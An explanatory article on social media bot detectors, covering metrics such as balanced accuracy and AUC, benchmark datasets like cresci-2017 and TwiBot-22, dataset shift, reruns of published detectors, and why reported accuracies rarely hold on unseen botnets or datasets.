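# Why the reported accuracy of social bot detectors often fails to hold on new datasets

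## What does a bot detector do, and what does its reported accuracy measure?

A social bot is a social media account run at least partly by software. Some bots pass on disaster warnings or links to new research papers. Others pad a politician's follower count, post spam, or repeat a campaign's messages under invented names. Platforms keep their detection methods secret, so journalists and social scientists depend on bot detectors built by outside researchers. These programs take an account's public data and label the account bot or human. Most of this research concerns Twitter (X since 2023). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025), a review of 49 publications, found that researchers in the field favor it.

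Bot detectors often score above 95% accuracy on the public datasets that researchers use to compare them, and *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes some results as nearly perfect. The same detectors often do much worse on accounts that somebody else collected. An accuracy figure measures how well a detector performs on a particular set of accounts, labelled in a particular way.

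### What counts as a bot

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, defined a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. This definition is widely used. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, require only that software control the account in part. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, start from the much narrower idea of automated accounts that malicious actors operate to manipulate public opinion.

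*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) distinguishes deception from malice, since an account can pose as a person without meaning harm, and a spam account can do harm without much of a disguise. Academic disciplines also define the term differently. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault's *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), security researchers wrote "socialbot" for an adversary with a fabricated identity, while social scientists wrote "social bot" for almost any automation on a platform. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) excludes human spammers and trolls, however malicious, but it also describes "cyborgs", which are people assisted by software or bots assisted by people. A detector that labels every account as either bot or human has to put cyborgs in one of those categories, even though they fit neither well.

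Datasets differ in what they count as a bot. Yang and colleagues count an account that openly posts computer-generated art as a bot, but such an account falls outside the task in *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), which was to find bots with malicious goals. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) treated fake followers, the accounts that sellers supply to inflate a customer's follower count, as a different kind of anomalous account from bots. Later benchmarks count those same accounts as bots.

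### How researchers build and test a detector

Most detectors are supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. Researchers first collect accounts, for instance by buying fake followers or sampling the users of a hashtag. They then label each account as bot or human, either by inspecting it or by applying a rule. Next they turn each account into a list of numbers, called features. Ferrara and colleagues sort the usual features into six groups: profile data, the account's contacts, the network of retweets and mentions, and the timing, wording and sentiment of posts.

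The features can be simple. Yang and colleagues used only 20, all from the profile. One is the number of tweets divided by the account's age in hours. Another scores a username by how common its pairs of characters are in two million real usernames, so a random-looking name made of rare pairs scores low.

A learning algorithm then searches for a function from features to labels that makes as few errors as possible on the training accounts. A popular choice is the random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree labels an account by asking a series of yes/no questions about its features, and the forest assigns the label that most trees chose. Newer detectors apply language models to the text of posts, or neural networks to the graph of who follows whom.

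Researchers hold back some of the labelled accounts to test the detector. Feng and colleagues divided TwiBot-20 at random into 70% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. Five-fold cross-validation is also common; each fifth of the accounts serves once as the test set while the detector trains on the rest. Either way, the test accounts come from the same collection as the training accounts. The test can therefore expose a detector that has merely memorised individual accounts, but if every bot in the collection came from one seller, it can't expose a detector that has learned the habits of that seller's bots.

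### From a confusion matrix to a score

Suppose a test set holds 200 bots and 800 humans, and a detector labels them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Labelled bot | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 150 | 50 |
| Humans | 40 | 760 |

This is a confusion matrix, and all but one of the usual measures come straight from its four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all accounts with the right label | 910/1,000 = 0.91 |
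| Recall | share of bots that the detector flags | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | share of humans that it flags | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Precision | share of flagged accounts that are bots | 150/190 = 0.79 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the shares of bots and of humans with the right label | (0.75 + 0.95)/2 = 0.85 |

The accuracy of 0.91 is only modestly better than the 0.80 that a program would score on this test set by labeling every account human. That program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. F1 can also mislead, because it ignores the humans whom the detector labels correctly. In midterm-2018, a dataset from that year's United States elections, 84% of the accounts are bots, so calling every account a bot gives an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.91. Hays and colleagues report balanced accuracy alongside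 accuracy and F1 for this reason.

A detector can also have high precision but very low recall, so quoting either number alone can be badly misleading. Cresci and colleagues tested a published set of 22 rules for spotting fake followers on 1,950 humans and 1,950 purchased accounts. Nearly all the accounts the rules flagged were fake (precision 0.974), but the rules missed about 94% of the fakes (recall 0.062).

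AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. Many detectors give each account a score and label it a bot if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to rank humans above bots. An AUC of 0.95 means that a bot outscores a human in 95% of such random pairs, not that 95% of accounts are labeled correctly.

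### The main benchmark datasets

Seven datasets recur throughout this literature. The counts below come from *TwiBot-22*, by Feng, Tan and colleagues, except those for caverlee-2011 and gilani-2017, which come from Hays and colleagues, who obtained the original files.

| Dataset | Published | Bots | Humans | Source of the bots | Source of the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 2011 | 22,223 | 19,276 | Accounts that took the bait of decoy accounts | Legitimate users, after a partly automated check |
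| cresci-2015 | 2015 | 3,351 | 1,950 | Fake followers from three online sellers | Volunteers who solved a CAPTCHA; users of an Italian election hashtag, after a manual check |
| cresci-2017 | 2017 | 10,894 | 3,474 | Several groups of spambots, plus the fake followers of cresci-2015 | Users who answered a question from the researchers |
| gilani-2017 | 2017 | 1,492 | 1,939 | Sample of Twitter's live stream, with labels from four students | Same sample, same students |
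| midterm-2018 | 2019 | 42,446 | 8,092 | Accounts with suspiciously correlated creation and posting times | Participants in the election debate, picked by hand |
| TwiBot-20 | 2021 | 6,589 | 5,237 | Crawl outward from 40 seed users, with labels mostly from crowdworkers | Same crawl; verified accounts count as human |
| TwiBot-22 | 2022 | 139,943 | 860,057 | Crawl outward from one conference's account, with labels from a program | Same crawl, same program |

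For caverlee-2011, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 decoy accounts, described in *Seven Months with the Devils*, and called the accounts they caught "content polluters", not bots. For cresci-2017, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) investigated specific groups of accounts in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. One group was 991 accounts that retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes of each new post, and another promoted a mobile app for hiring artists. To find humans, the team sent a simple question to random users and kept only those who replied.

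For gilani-2017 and the two TwiBot datasets, researchers collected a single pool of accounts and then labelled them as bots or humans. For cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-2018, researchers collected the bots and the humans in different ways, so a detector may be able to separate the two groups using differences in how they were collected, without learning anything about automation.

TwiBot-22 has 1,000,000 accounts, too many to label by hand. Experts labelled 1,000 of them, and software used those labels to label the other 999,000. The software agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the accounts set aside for checking, though how far to trust any of these labels is a separate problem. The dataset is still in use, for example in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025).

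### Botometer

Social scientists have mostly used Botometer rather than building their own detectors. Indiana University released it in May 2014 as "Bot or Not?". *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a public service that computed more than a thousand features per account and had already answered over a million requests. It was first trained on the caverlee-2011 data, and other datasets were added later. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) gives AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 for the early versions, which were random forests. An account's score was the fraction of trees that classified it as a bot, but users commonly misread the score as the probability that the account was a bot. Version 3 added scores that users can interpret more like probabilities, and version 4 used a separate classifier for each class of bot. A lighter edition, BotometerLite, needs only profile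 data. In 2023 Twitter ended the free data access that this kind of research relied on.

### Dataset shift

Each account has features x and a label y, which is 1 for a bot and 0 for a human. A collection of labelled accounts is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors as p(y given x) · p(x) or as p(x given y) · p(y). A test on held-out accounts estimates how well the detector performs on accounts from the same distribution as its training data. Dataset shift means that the accounts it later classifies come from a different p(x, y). The difference can be in p(x), in p(y), or in the relationship between features and labels.

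A change in p(x) means that the detector is applied to different kinds of accounts, while the relationship between features and labels stays the same. Yang and colleagues (2024) mention languages other than English as an example. A detector trained mostly on English-language accounts has to extrapolate when it classifies Italian ones, even if the same signs distinguish bots in both languages.

A change in p(y) is a change in the share of bots, which is 14% in TwiBot-22 and 84% in midterm-2018. If bots and humans each look the same as before, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but accuracy can still change. The accuracy of the invented detector above would fall from 0.91 to 0.78 at midterm-2018's share of bots.

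A change in p(y given x) reduces accuracy the most, because the same features now indicate the other label. The fake followers in cresci-2015 have about 58 tweets each, compared with about 1,350 for each human, so a detector trained on them could learn that accounts with few tweets are bots. But cresci-2017 also contains a group of 433 job-advert spammers with roughly 13,400 tweets each, while its humans average about 2,400, so that rule is backwards for those accounts. Yang and colleagues (2019) found pairs of datasets where a detector trained on one had an AUC below 0.5 on the other, which they interpreted as a sign of contradictory labels.

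They also offered a milder explanation, that 20 profile features capture too little. Tweet counts alone make the quiet follower and the busy spammer look like opposites, and adding a feature for the links they post might resolve the conflict. But if two research teams mean different things by "bot", no extra feature will help, because the art account's features x stay the same while its label y depends on who is labelling. A new dataset usually brings all of these changes at once.

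### Same data, new data, real use

People who ask whether a detector "really" reaches its published accuracy may have any of three things in mind.

Readers may want to know whether someone else would get the same result by running the same method on the same data. A matching result confirms the calculation but doesn't show how well the method works on other accounts. Even this check can be difficult, because several datasets are shared as little more than lists of account numbers, and accounts disappear. *BotSSCL* (2024) collected the gilani-2017 accounts again in March 2023 and ended up with 2,315 of 2,652, having also removed 18 that were labeled both bot and human.

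To check whether a result holds on new data, a researcher can either retrain the method on the new dataset or test an already trained detector on it. Feng, Tan and colleagues ran 35 detectors on nine datasets, but they split each dataset into training and test accounts, so a good score generally shows that the method can learn that dataset when given examples from it. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. This test is harder, and its result is closer to what a user of a finished tool needs to know.

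Finally, they may want to know whether the result holds in use, or, in the words of Hays and colleagues, whether bot detection is "fit for downstream use". A social scientist who runs a detector over the users of a political hashtag has no labels to check against and doesn't know the share of bots. One way to check is to look at the flagged accounts, as Gallwitz and Kreil did with hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Benchmarks can't replace this check, because success in use also depends on what the study is about. A detector that flags automated weather feeds is correct by the broad definition of a bot, but those feeds will inflate a count of covert propagandists.

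## Do published detectors score the same when other researchers rerun them?

Published detectors usually score the same if the rerun keeps the original code and accounts. But a different mix of familiar datasets, or a new threshold, can change a detector's accuracy or F1 by ten points or more. Outside researchers cannot fully rerun some of the best-known detectors.

### Four detectors on 20 datasets

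*Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022) compared four much-cited detectors on 20 public datasets. Cresci and colleagues' detector needs no labelled examples. It turns each account's timeline into a DNA-like string of letters (A for an ordinary tweet, C for a retweet, T for a reply) and treats accounts that share unusually long strings as bots. Efthimion and colleagues' detector uses tweet counts, follower counts and profile descriptions in a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes. The other two are Botometer and a detector by Kudugunta and Ferrara that combines many weak classifiers over ten profile features.

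For their first test, Torusdağ's team stayed with datasets from the original studies. They trained on 80% of the accounts, tested on the rest and left the settings in the shared code alone. Botometer is missing from this test, for reasons that come up below. These are the accuracies:

| Accounts from | Cresci | Efthimion | Kudugunta and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci's study | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
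| Efthimion's study (datasets with tweets) | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Kudugunta and Ferrara's study | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All three studies | no tweets for some accounts | 0.94 | 0.98 |

When rerun, the Efthimion and Kudugunta detectors scored about what their makers had published. The Cresci method got an F1 of only 0.18 on its makers' own data, where they had reported 0.95. Torusdağ and colleagues attribute the gap to scoring, because the original team had counted all the accounts and not just a held-out fifth. When Torusdağ and colleagues counted all the accounts, they got 0.95 too. This explanation is a little puzzling, because the method clustered all the accounts in both cases and a random fifth of them should score about as well as the whole. Some other step probably differed as well.

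The 0.95 score also depends on which bots are in the dataset. Cresci's team had used two groups of spammers, the retweeters of the candidate in Rome and a group that advertised Amazon products. Kudugunta and Ferrara's data also include the 3,457 accounts that promoted the app for hiring artists, and the F1 over all accounts was then 0.31. So the published figure was correct, but specific to the first two groups.

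Torusdağ and colleagues then trained the two profile-based detectors on all these older datasets and tested them on datasets that neither original paper had used. The Efthimion detector's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.83. The Kudugunta and Ferrara detector's accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.88. It was lowest on a mix of self-declared bots and accounts that Botometer users had sent feedback about, and highest on celebrities and bots that post links to pornography.

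They also found that the Efthimion features are so coarse that the 14,368 accounts of cresci-2017 produced only 120 different feature vectors, so the detector cannot tell most accounts from many others. Kudugunta and Ferrara's detector labeled 101 of 517 accounts differently depending on which of two datasets it had trained on.

Torusdağ and colleagues recommended Botometer, although they never ran it. Its interface scores only accounts that still exist, and many in the datasets no longer existed. The researchers took Botometer's figures from its developers' papers and repeated the developers' experiments with the two profile-based detectors. Botometer version 4 had the highest precision in all four combinations of training and test data that they could set up, and version 3 had the highest AUC in 30 of 42 pairings.

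The advantage is plausible, because Botometer also uses tweets and network data. But the comparison is between the developers' own scores and scores that outsiders obtained, on copies of the data that did not fully match. Botometer's scores were also uneven, with an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 for some pairs of training and test datasets, but 0.45 when it was trained on gilani-2017 and tested on either cresci-stock-2018 or cresci-rtbust-2019.

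### Thirty-five detectors on nine datasets

The largest rerun is in the TwiBot-22 paper. Feng and colleagues re-implemented 35 detectors and ran each five times on every dataset that contained the data it needed, always training and testing within one dataset. The table shows the best-performing detector on each of the nine datasets, next to SGBot, their version of the 20-feature detector by Yang and colleagues. SGBot is one of only 13 detectors that ran on all nine.

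| Dataset | Best detector | Its accuracy | SGBot's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | LOBO | 0.984 | 0.771 |
| gilani-2017 | SGBot | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| cresci-2017 | Lee | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| midterm-2018 | BotHunter | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | Knauth | 0.887 | 0.813 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | Lee | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | Abreu and Miller (tie) | 0.774 | 0.755 |
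| TwiBot-20 | HGT | 0.869 | 0.816 |
| TwiBot-22 | BotRGCN | 0.797 | 0.751 |

No detector came first on more than two datasets, and the only one to come first on two was a 2011 random forest by the team that set out the decoy accounts. Some of the wins mean little. Five of the datasets lack tweets and network data, so only 14 detectors could run on them. On botometer-feedback-2019, whose test set has only about 50 accounts, the Miller detector tied for first place with an F1 of zero, which means it caught no bots.

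Rankings also changed between the two TwiBot datasets, which are supposed to be the most alike. HGT, a graph neural network, ranked first on TwiBot-20 and twelfth on TwiBot-22, while GCN, a much simpler graph network, rose from thirteenth to third. Feng and colleagues concluded that graph-based detectors are generally the strongest. The top three results on TwiBot-22 are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the program that labelled the dataset used graph networks of the same three designs.

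Feng and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 2.7 points lower on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20. But they averaged 35 detectors on TwiBot-20 and only 29 on TwiBot-22, because six could not handle its million accounts. One of the six, by Dehghan and colleagues, came close to the highest accuracy on TwiBot-20 but ran out of memory on TwiBot-22. For the 29 detectors that ran on both, average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 0.738 to 0.700. Feng and colleagues suggest that bots have become better at disguise, though the two datasets also differ in how they were labelled and in their share of bots.

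Feng and colleagues describe the test set as a random tenth of the data, which should make it about 14% bots, but the scores rule this out. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + E), where TP is the share of test accounts that are correctly flagged bots and E is the share that the detector misclassified. The Miller detector has an accuracy of 0.304, so E is 0.696, and its F1 is 0.453. Solving for TP gives 0.29, so at least 29% of the test accounts were bots. A program that called every account human would therefore have an accuracy of at most about 0.71. NameBot, which looks only at usernames, called almost every account human and got 0.706, slightly more than the average of all 29 detectors.

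Botometer did badly in this rerun, with an accuracy of 0.531 on TwiBot-20 and 0.499 on TwiBot-22. This doesn't really contradict Torusdağ and colleagues, because the developers' figures they copied came from versions trained afresh for each experiment, whereas Feng's team used the finished service. Nearly all the other detectors in the rerun had been trained on accounts from the dataset they were tested on.

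### A finding that held while the numbers changed

A rerun can also test a broader finding. In 2019, Yang and colleagues asked whether a detector should be trained on all available labelled accounts. They trained random forests on profile data from different subsets of the datasets, then judged each forest by cross-validation, by its results on accounts from outside the training data, and by its agreement with a widely adopted reference. The forest that best balanced the three measures was trained on only some of the datasets. They saw this selection as a way to cope with noisy training data.

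In *Social Bot Detection*, a Carleton College team repeated the study and reached the same conclusion about subsets, but their best models scored higher than the originals and needed fewer datasets. The team suspected that differences in the data and in how they had calculated the features explained this. They also mentioned that Twitter's interface limited their requests and that they had collected some accounts later.

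This supports the advice to select training data more than it supports any particular selection. Yang and colleagues chose their training subset partly by its results on the outside accounts. Because they compared many subsets, the top score is partly due to luck, and a second team with slightly different data could easily choose a different subset. The higher scores also don't show that the original detector was better than its makers thought, since the accounts had changed in the meantime.

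Repeating a study on the same data checks the calculation and can show that the result depended on a lucky split between training and test data. It can't reveal wrong labels, because both teams use the same ones. If the second team reuses the original code, it will reproduce any mistake in that code. Writing new code tests whether the published description was complete, but a different score is then hard to interpret.

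Two groups tested Kudugunta and Ferrara's detector and got different accuracies. Torusdağ and colleagues used the original code and got 0.98 and 0.99 on collections built largely from the cresci-2017 groups. Feng and colleagues used their own implementation and got 0.883 on cresci-2017. Differences in the mix of accounts may explain part of the gap. Another possible cause is that the detector balances the classes by blending similar real accounts into synthetic ones. If a program does this before setting aside the test accounts, the test set will contain near-copies of training accounts, which inflates the score.

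### Reruns from 2026

Recent reruns show how much depends on the threshold. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, tested BotRGCN and a related graph network, RGT, as rivals to their own detector. On TwiBot-20 their scores for the graph networks were within about two points of those from 2022. On TwiBot-22 they were far apart:

| Detector on TwiBot-22 | Accuracy, 2022 | Accuracy, 2026 | F1, 2022 | F1, 2026 |
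|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 0.797 | 0.669 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| RGT | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.567 |

BotRGCN's accuracy fell by 13 points between the 2022 and 2026 results, but its F1 stayed about the same. If both teams tested on a set with 29% bots, BotRGCN caught about 47% of the bots in 2022, and 73% of the accounts it flagged were bots. In 2026 it caught about 78% of the bots, but only 46% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Lowering the threshold for flagging an account has this effect. Qian and colleagues chose the threshold for their own detector by maximising F1 on validation data, and they probably set the thresholds for the other detectors in a similar way. Their AUC for BotRGCN was 0.776, but the main tables of the 2022 paper give only accuracy and F1, so there is nothing to compare it with.

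*TRACE-Bot* (2026) reran 11 open-source detectors on two datasets of newer bots, which are driven by language models. One detector, LMBot, which combines a language model with information from the follower network, had an accuracy of 0.897 on Fox8-23 and 0.485 on BotSim-24. BotSim-24 comes from Reddit, so a detector designed for Twitter may lack the information it uses.

La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, retrained published detectors with five-fold cross-validation on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011. BotBuster, which was not among Feng's 35 detectors, ranked first on all three datasets. They also tested language models without training them. A small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled 51% of TwiBot-20 correctly with no examples in its prompt.

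Some papers compare their models with published scores instead of rerunning the older detectors. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) compares the 2022 figures for BotRGCN and RGT with results for its own models on a balanced sample of 30,000 TwiBot-22 accounts. The researchers warn that the comparison is approximate. The accuracy figures are barely comparable, because labeling every account human scores 0.50 on a balanced sample and about 0.71 on the 2022 test set.

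### Missing code, lucky seeds and unequal copies

Botometer is the hardest detector to rebuild because its code is not public, it uses more than a thousand features, and its developers keep changing it. Torusdağ and colleagues considered recreating the vanished accounts on Twitter so that Botometer could score them, but the public datasets lack details it needs, such as the colour of a profile's links. Smaller projects can also be hard to rebuild. Qian and colleagues had no official code for a detector called BotCF, and one of its components could not process the full TwiBot-22 network, so they wrote their own version and replaced that component. If such a version scores poorly, the replacement may be the cause.

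Sometimes one team reports conflicting scores for the same detector. In its main results, the TwiBot-22 paper gives a graph network by Alhosseini and colleagues an accuracy of 0.477 on TwiBot-22, but a later comparison lists the same unmodified detector at 0.707.

Scores also vary by chance, because training usually starts from random numbers and a different seed gives a slightly different detector. For most of the 35 detectors, accuracy varied by less than a point or two between runs, but the F1 of one text-based detector, BGSRD, averaged 0.21 on TwiBot-22 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Even small variations matter when the claimed improvements are small. The detector in *RABot* (2026) beat the best earlier ones by 0.34 to 0.93 points on three datasets, averaged over five runs with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.34 points. Some of those leads are clearly larger than the variation between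 seeds. But Feng's and Qian's teams reported accuracies two points apart for a plain GCN on TwiBot-20, so a lead of less than one point could easily come from how a team set up its baselines.

Finally, two teams that name the same dataset may not have the same accounts. Hays and colleagues obtained the original files of gilani-2017 and caverlee-2011, which held at least 35% more users than the copies in the Bot Repository, the shared collection where most researchers download them. The repository's copy of gilani-2017 also has fewer features. For two other datasets, astroturf and varol-2017, the repository had only lists of account numbers. Hays and colleagues left these out because too much time had passed to collect the accounts again.

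| Dataset | Copy | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | Original files, Hays and colleagues | 1,492 | 1,939 |
| gilani-2017 | Torusdağ and colleagues | 1,090 | 1,413 |
| gilani-2017 | Feng and colleagues | 1,090 | 1,394 |
| cresci-2017 | Feng and colleagues | 10,894 | 3,474 |
| cresci-2017 | Botometer's developers, as quoted by Torusdağ and colleagues | 7,049 | 2,764 |
| cresci-2017 | Torusdağ and colleagues, humans with usable tweets only | 10,894 | 1,083 |

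The missing accounts are unlikely to be a random sample. In the last row, two thirds of the humans are missing because their tweet data were out of order, but no bots are. This raises the share of bots from 76% to 91%, so a program that called every account a bot would gain 15 points of accuracy.

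## How far does performance fall on datasets a detector has not seen?

Most detectors do only a little better than guessing on a dataset they did not train on. When Hays and colleagues trained on every dataset but one, balanced accuracy on the omitted dataset was between 0.52 and 0.57 in six cases out of ten. The drop depends heavily on which bots are new, and the same detector can catch nearly every account in one unfamiliar botnet but almost none in another.

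### Leaving out one botnet

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, measured how well detectors handle unseen bots with a test called "leave one botnet out". They collected more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups. Some groups came from cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and gilani-2017. Others were large botnets, such as 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, and 500,000 "bursty bots" that posted a few tweets right after sign-up and then stopped. To find humans, the team started from one real user, then added the accounts that user followed, the accounts those followed, and so on for up to four steps, assuming that real people rarely follow bots. They described each account by 30 features of its profile and tweets.

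By the usual standard, these bots were easy to detect. On a mix of about 105,000 bots and as many humans, the best of five standard algorithms labelled 97.8% of the held-out accounts correctly. The LOBO test then went as follows:

1. Draw 500 accounts at random from each group that has at least that many, so that the giant botnets don't dominate, and add as many humans as there are bots.
2. Train a detector on 70% of these accounts, with every botnet represented, and test it on the rest.
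3. Remove one botnet from the training data and train a second detector on what remains.
4. Run the second detector on the botnet it has never seen, and record the share of accounts it labels as bots.
5. Repeat all this 100 times for each botnet, with a fresh random draw each time.

Echeverría and colleagues' detector averaged 94.3% accuracy across 13 botnets when it had trained on the botnet being tested, and 57.5% when it had not. Few of the botnets were close to the 57.5% average. Without training on them, the detector still caught 98.1% of the bursty bots, but only about 2% of two groups of ordinary spammers and 0.7% of one group of social spambots. The researchers describe this last group as retweeters of an Italian politician, but its label and size (3,320 accounts) better match the app promoters in cresci-2017.

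For nearly all the botnets, including these three, the standard deviation between draws was under four percentage points, so an unlucky sample can't explain the failures. Training on more accounts didn't help. In a separate run with 20 groups and up to 30,000 accounts from each, the average on unseen botnets was 54.9%.

Step 4 includes no human accounts, so "accuracy" on an unseen botnet is just recall, and 50% is not a chance level. Scores could range from 0% for a program that flagged nobody to 100% for one that flagged everybody. Echeverría and colleagues called their average almost as bad as random, which seems too harsh. Their full detector labelled about 94% of a half-human test set correctly, so it can't have flagged more than about 12% of the humans. If the second detector flagged no larger a share of humans, a recall of 57.5% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at least 0.73. For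 the app promoters, the same calculation gives about 0.5 at best.

Some of the botnets treated as unseen were probably in the training data. One group consists of 721 fake followers from cresci-2017. Three others, with 624, 64 and 33 accounts, are the fake followers that Cresci's team bought for cresci-2015. These three add up to exactly 721, and the later dataset reused the earlier purchases, so they are almost certainly the same accounts. The two groups large enough for the balanced test scored 86.7% and 88.8%, each with the same accounts in the training data. Without these two groups, the average on unseen botnets drops to 52.0%.

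The 94.3% is also odd, because the figures behind it are suspiciously uniform, between 93.9% and 95.2% for all 13 botnets, and match the detector's accuracy on bots and humans together. They may therefore be overall accuracies rather than results for each botnet. The comparison still holds, because the team's next experiment includes a cleaner version of it.

### How many examples a detector needs

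Echeverría and colleagues next moved accounts from the missing botnet into the training data, starting with two and doubling up to 256, and tested on the remaining accounts. They repeated this 50 times with different accounts. Average recall over the 13 botnets rose from 58.5% with no examples to 83.4% with 32 examples and 91.7% with 256.

The table shows nine of the botnets. The last column gives the share of accounts that scored above 0.5 in a separate check, in which the team ran Botometer on up to 1,000 accounts from each group.

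| Botnet | Recall, no examples | Recall, 32 examples | Recall, 256 examples | Flagged by Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 99.9% | 100% | no figure |
| Bursty bots | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot, another detector | 86.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 7.7% |
| Fake followers (cresci-2017) | 86.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Social spambots, group 1 | 64.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 92.4% |
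| Social spambots, group 2 | 0.8% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Traditional spambots, group 1 | 1.7% | 49.4% | 81.6% | 98.3% |
| Traditional spambots, group 4 (job offers) | 4.0% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Hand-labelled bots with about 100,000 followers | 64.2% | 74.2% | 95.3% | 10.9% |

With 32 examples from the second group of social spambots, the detector's recall on that group rose from 0.8% to 94.9%, presumably because the accounts are so similar that a few are enough to identify the rest. This helps someone who has already found part of a botnet, but they would need another way to find the first 32 accounts, since the detector would have missed nearly all of them.

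Other groups improved more slowly. Echeverría and colleagues singled out the accounts caught by honeypots (decoy accounts), whose score they said barely rose with 256 examples (80.0% to 84.3%). However, the letters that identify the botnets seem to be shifted by one place in these results. If so, the honeypot accounts are the group that went from 33.7% to 69.6%, a larger gain but still the lowest final score of the 13 groups. On a map that places accounts with similar features close together, the honeypot accounts are mostly among the humans.

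### Botometer on the same botnets

Botometer's results look almost opposite to the LOBO detector's. Botometer flagged 99.4% of the social spambots that the LOBO detector missed, but only 2.8% of the bursty bots that the LOBO detector caught.

Training data may explain much of this. Botometer flagged more than 90% of the accounts in nearly every group from the Cresci datasets, and its developers had been adding public datasets to its training data over the years. If they had already added cresci-2017, testing Botometer on those spambots was like testing a detector on its own dataset. Outside the Cresci groups, recall ranged from zero to 83%. Botometer did best on two botnets that had attacked journalists in 2017, flagging 83% of one and 59% of the other. It flagged 28% of the honeypot accounts.

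Some of the low figures are not clear failures. The DeBot group contains accounts that another program had flagged for suspiciously synchronised posting, so the 7.7% partly measures disagreement between two detectors. Botometer flagged about 1% of the accounts with millions of followers. These come from gilani-2017, where students judged them to be bots, but many readers would hesitate to call a celebrity's or broadcaster's automated feed a social bot. The result for the bursty bots is a clearer failure, because their average score was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a somewhat lower threshold would not have caught them.

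### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The LOBO test uses new bots, but its humans always come from the same crawl, so it can't show whether a detector would wrongly flag people unlike those it trained on. Hays and colleagues varied both the bots and the humans by training a random forest on one benchmark dataset and testing it on each of the others.

The forests used only four features, because nearly all the datasets have them: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets, and public lists that include the account. Two datasets lacked the list count, so forests trained or tested on them used the other three features. Each forest did well on held-out accounts from its own dataset. On other datasets, most did no better than random guessing or putting every account in the same class.

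Some balanced accuracies were well below 0.5, probably because a rule learned from one dataset was backwards in another. For example, a rule that flags accounts with few tweets would catch the fake followers but miss the job-advert spammers, which tweet often. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags every account with fewer than 100 tweets. In its own dataset, it flags 90% of bots and 20% of humans, so its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. In the next dataset, it flags 20% of bots and 50% of humans, so its balanced accuracy is (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.35. Swapping the labels, so that accounts with at least 100 tweets are flagged instead, would raise the second score to 0.65. The tweet count is still informative there, but labelled accounts from the new dataset are needed to tell whether a low count suggests a bot or a human.

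Performance also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Forests trained on other datasets often did fairly well on yang-2013, a collection of 1,000 spammers who posted malicious links and 10,000 other users, but forests trained on yang-2013 did poorly on other datasets. A good score in one direction therefore doesn't show that two datasets are alike.

### Training on every dataset but one

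One possible remedy is to combine datasets, in the hope that together they cover most kinds of bot. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a forest on all the datasets except one and evaluating it on the one left out. The middle column below appears to give the balanced accuracy on held-out accounts from the training datasets.

| Dataset left out | On the training datasets | On the dataset left out |
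|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
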